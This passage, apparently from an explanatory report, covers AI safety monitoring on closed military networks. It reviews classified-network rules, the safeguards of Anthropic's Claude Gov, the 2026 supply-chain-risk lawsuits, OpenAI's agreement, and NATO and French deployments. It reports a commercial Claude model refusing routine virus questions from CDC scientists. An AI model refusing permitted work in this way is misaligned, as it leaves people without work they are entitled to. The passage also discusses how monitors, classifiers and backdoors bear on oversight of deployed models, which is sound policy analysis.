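A deployer outside China can choose which of Qwen3Guard's flags to act on. The model names the category behind each flag, and *Qwen3 Guard*, Mozilla.ai's guide to using the model with the company's software, shows that a program can read that category directly. The Munich clinic could ignore flags for politically sensitive topics and act on the rest. It should first check some of the messages flagged as political, in case the model has put a real threat in the wrong category.

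## Defence: safety monitoring on closed military networks

Military secrecy rules can stop a deployer from using a safety tool even when the tool's provider is in the same country. An American intelligence analyst, for example, can't paste a secret report into OpenAI's free moderation service. The check has to run inside the closed network, and anyone who reads its alerts needs a security clearance. Details of how this works in practice are rarely public, but many came out in the lawsuits Anthropic filed in 2026 against the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War.

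### How secrecy rules decide which tools are available

The United States classifies information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on how much damage its disclosure could do. A person needs a clearance for that level and a work-related reason to read it. A computer system that handles it needs an authorisation, in which a senior official formally accepts the risks of running the system. A safety classifier reads whatever users type, so it needs approval for the same data as the chatbot it checks.

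For cloud services, the department sorts data into impact levels:

| Impact level | Data | Where a hosted safety tool can run |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public and other low-risk information | An authorised commercial cloud |
| 4 | Controlled but unclassified information, such as medical records | A cloud with stricter controls |
| 5 | More sensitive unclassified information, including some national security systems | A cloud that keeps government customers separate from others |
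| 6 | Information classified up to Secret | A closed network with cleared staff |

Top Secret data is outside this scale and has its own clouds.

The department vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it the clearance a company needs for Top Secret projects, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Claude received a separate authorisation for Impact Levels 4 and 5 in June 2025. A start-up that makes only classifiers may not have the money to wait that long, so the military's choice of tools probably favours large companies.

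A closed network can still use hosted tools. Large American cloud companies run separate clouds for Secret and Top Secret data, with cleared staff and no connection to the public internet. If one of them offered a moderation service there, the text it checked would stay inside the network. The company that trained the classifier would learn nothing about the traffic unless it also had cleared staff there.

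New software can enter an air-gapped network on approved drives or through a data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction. The department then tests the software before approving it, so a classifier on the network may stay out of date for weeks.

Reviewers with security clearances may be harder to find than good monitoring software. If 2,000 analysts each send a chatbot 50 requests a day and a classifier wrongly flags 1% of them, it produces 1,000 false alarms a day. If one reviewer can check 200 a day, the network needs five full-time cleared reviewers for the false alarms alone.

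### What Anthropic could and couldn't see

The department has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, since March 2025. It gets them through other companies' platforms. The California court's order describes how their safeguards differ from those on the commercial models:

| Safeguard | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov on the department's systems |
|---|---|---|
| Training that shapes the model's behaviour | Yes | Yes |
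| Monitoring of prompts | Detects harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervenes | Records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see, and can't intervene |
| Usage policy | Standard restrictions | Fewer restrictions, which Anthropic can enforce only through the contract |

Anthropic also can't see the department's prompts, and it can't alter a model or shut it down after delivery. The model doesn't change by itself. To change its behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the department and the cloud companies test before anyone uses it. This account comes from a declaration by Anthropic's head of public sector business, who had an interest in showing that the company posed no threat. But the government offered no evidence against the account and relied on the declaration's description of the testing.

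So the provider does no abuse monitoring of Claude Gov. The risk scores could support cross-session detection, but only if somebody at the department compares them. *Anthropic vs DoW 6 The Court Rules* recounts that Anthropic's cleared employees adapted a Claude model to the classified setting before deployment. That work gives them some idea of what the model might do there, but not of what its users ask for.

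An incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, shows why government customers want different safeguards. In 2025, the commercial Claude model the agency was using refused some of its requests. Questions about dangerous viruses are routine for the agency's scientists but can look like misuse when they come from an anonymous customer. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and the agency apparently did not complain about how Anthropic handled it.

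Without logs, a provider may have to ask how customers are using its model. In early 2026, an Anthropic executive asked about a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports identified the contractor as Palantir, a data analysis company, and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later assured the department that the company had no objection. The department still cited the question as a reason to distrust Anthropic, which may discourage other providers from asking.

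The same problem arose more seriously in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, when a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. The American military was choosing targets with the help of Palantir's Maven system, which reportedly ran Claude. In June, The Next Web reported that Amodei did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, though he said a human makes the final decision. In November, Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) described press reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence, unheeded warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had published no findings by 26 November, so it remains unclear whether Claude played any part in choosing the school as a target. Anthropic could not settle this from its own records because it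 has none of the prompts.

### From a contract dispute to a security designation

Anthropic's contract terms for the department had always prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on a new military platform, the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be catastrophic, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

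On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk if it refused, or to use emergency production powers to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, noted that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second implied it was essential to it.

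Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. On 2 March Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was leading the negotiations, wrote the memorandum that called Anthropic an unacceptable security threat. The formal designation followed on 3 March, and the department soon ordered its units to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. But on 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote that "we are very close here".

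Hegseth relied on two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts:

| | Section 3252 of the military procurement code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise "subvert" it | The same kinds of sabotage, but also extract data or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
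| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the department, 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

Judge Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. She also found that Anthropic did not fit section 3252's definition of a risk, because the law targets hidden sabotage and Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and argued instead that it could no longer trust the company. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) predicted that the government would appeal.

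The majority in Washington saw no link between the exclusion and Anthropic's views. In the passage quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and that the department had still awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The department acted only when Anthropic refused the contract term. Judge Lin drew the opposite conclusion, because the department had accepted the restrictions for about two years before the dispute and raised the idea of a security risk only after the disagreement reached the press.

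The government's own filings in California also complicate the majority's explanation. In them, the government expressed concern that Anthropic could secretly change a future model regardless of what the contract allowed. If that was the real worry, accepting "all lawful uses" would not have removed it.

### A vendor's influence as a security risk

The argument that won in the D.C. Circuit in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) starts from the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude, which had stopped the model from doing tasks for government users more than once. When the dispute over the overseas operation arose, the department could not be sure that Claude would work as needed. This argument does not depend on a "kill switch" or secret access.

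To fit this into the 2018 law, the majority read "manipulate" as skilfully arranging or controlling something and "deny" as declining to allow it, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). On this reading, neither word requires a bad motive, so a company that trains its model to refuse certain tasks manipulates the model to deny its use, even if it does so openly and for good reasons.

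Anthropic replied that it can't alter a model after delivery. The court accepted that but said the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". A military that wants current AI has to keep replacing its models, and Anthropic shapes each new one in training. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), the government's lawyer also warned at the May hearing of a "very real prospect of new red lines".

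The technical part of this argument is sound, because ordinary tests might miss a backdoor in a new model. But any developer could plant one, including whichever company replaces Anthropic. Judge Lin also noted that the department tests each new Claude model before using it, and never explained in its records why this was not enough.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the department, defends the designation in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He argues that a military can't plan properly if a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses. This is a good reason to choose another supplier, but a weaker reason to forbid contractors to use the product in their work for the department, which is the power a designation adds.

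Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside nearby words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that Congress meant deceptive and deliberately subversive acts. In her view, the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's statements pointed to a narrower purpose.

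At the hearing, Anthropic's lawyer had argued that the department could simply stop buying Claude if the model didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). On 13 October the company asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, according to the petition quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had apparently not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would agree to a rehearing, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings for the executive branch. In the meantime the exclusion under the 2018 law stands.

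### What the ruling means for safeguards that vendors run

If the ruling survives, it could apply to most of the safety tools a provider might run for the military. A hosted classifier that blocks requests denies the use of a product more directly than training does, and its operator can change it quickly. A monitor that reports to the provider could raise other concerns, because the 2018 law also covers surveillance and data extraction. The safest design for a vendor is probably a monitor that only keeps records and leaves them with the customer. Claude Gov already had such a monitor, but it didn't protect Anthropic, because the department objected to the model's training and the contract.

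However, the law does not ban such safeguards. It lets an agency head exclude a supplier after finding that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. A provider can keep its safeguards if they suit the department.

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Department of War within hours of Hegseth's post about Anthropic, and published parts of it in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The department may use the models for all lawful purposes, but OpenAI's red lines include mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. OpenAI says its models run only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones. It also says that it operates the safety software itself, can update the classifiers, and involves engineers and safety researchers with security clearances.

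| | Anthropic's Claude Gov | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Lawful uses, with contractual exceptions | All lawful purposes, with red lines that OpenAI says the agreement protects |
| Who runs the safety software after deployment | The department's side | OpenAI |
| Can the company update classifiers? | It has no access to deployed systems | Yes |
| Cleared company staff | Helped adapt a model | Take part during deployment |

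On paper, OpenAI has more continuing influence over its deployed system than Anthropic had. This suggests the department objects less to a vendor having technical influence than to it claiming a right to refuse. It could also mean that OpenAI's classifiers won't block anything the department considers lawful. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo. His doubt is reasonable, although he runs a competitor that had just lost the department's business.

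Both red lines would be hard to enforce with a classifier. If an analyst asks a model to match a list of phone locations with names, the request looks the same whether the people are foreign soldiers or Americans, and whether or not a court has approved the search. Similarly, a request to identify a vehicle in an image doesn't show whether an officer will review the result before anyone fires. Cleared OpenAI staff could ask about the context, if they have a right to the answer. But they couldn't pass classified details to uncleared colleagues, so OpenAI's management might still know little about how the military uses its models.

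The department could also reduce a vendor's influence by doing more of the work itself. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) discusses the department's need for rights to modify and upgrade military AI without the original developer. With those rights, or with an open-weight model, the department could remove restrictions and add its own classifiers. It would then have to find and correct the model's faults without the people who know it best.

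### European and NATO networks

European armed forces have to consider foreign control as well as secrecy. In November 2025, Google announced that NATO's communications agency would buy an air-gapped version of Google's cloud, like the one the German military plans to use, for a training and analysis centre in Poland. This cloud runs without any connection to Google, so the company cannot log suspicious prompts as it usually does, and NATO or a contractor it appoints has to do the monitoring. As with a self-run classifier, an American order could make Google stop updates, but Google could not switch the system off and would have none of the system's data on its own servers.

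In January 2026 France's armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral, a French developer, that gives the military access to the company's models on French infrastructure. The ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, oversees the agreement. Mistral can't do its usual abuse monitoring there, because it receives no traffic from models that run on the ministry's machines. French ownership solves the jurisdiction problem, but the ministry still needs its own reviewers.

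NATO has an additional difficulty because its members keep many secrets from one another. If a user misused several national systems, each country might hold part of the evidence and have no authority to share it. Separate companies have a similar problem, but classification rules would also limit what the countries could say about a suspicious user.

### Internal audit, testing and command

Armed forces have some advantages in monitoring. Everyone on a classified network has a verified identity, and American agencies have had to monitor users of these networks for more than a decade to find people who leak secrets. A military monitor can therefore link one person's sessions much more reliably than a provider that sees only an account number. Like a bank, it can also check whether a request fits the person's job.

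But these advantages help only if somebody acts on what the monitoring finds. Jack Teixeira, a junior member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted classified documents online in 2022 and 2023. The Air Force's inspector general found that people in his unit knew of up to four occasions when he had looked at intelligence he didn't need, and had not fully reported them. The Air Force disciplined 15 people. The case did not involve AI, but an alert from a chatbot's classifier would go to the same kind of supervisor.

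Reviewers also need the technical skill to judge the activity they monitor. In 2025 ProPublica revealed that Microsoft had used engineers in China, supervised by Americans with security clearances, to help maintain the US Defense Department's cloud systems. Many of these supervisors lacked the skill to tell whether the engineers' commands were harmful. Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for this work after the report. An AI monitoring team could have the same weakness if the department chose its members for their clearances rather than their knowledge of how people misuse models.

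Testing before deployment can reveal problems that don't depend on a particular user. In a pilot the department described in January 2025, more than 200 clinicians and health analysts tried three language models on military medical tasks and recorded over 800 possible faults and biases. Staff who know the subject can therefore find many problems without the provider's help, but it is unclear how many they missed, and busy users don't look for faults as the participants did. The department also has less capacity for independent testing because Hegseth cut the staff of its operational testing office by roughly half in May 2025.

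Command responsibility is the last safeguard. Military law holds commanders responsible for the attacks they order, whatever software they use, and American policy requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". These rules give commanders a strong reason to check an AI system's advice. But command responsibility works mainly through investigations afterwards, and the public cannot judge how well it works when the findings stay secret, as in the Minab case.

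None of this evidence gives a detection rate for misuse of AI on a classified network, and no outsider could easily measure one. The department could have cleared testers plant simulated misuse, as banks could, and publish the percentages detected without revealing the prompts. It could also tell the model's developer, in unclassified terms, which kinds of failure the tests exposed. Anthropic learns about Claude Gov's faults only through the department's feedback, so a fault that nobody reports may reappear in the next version.
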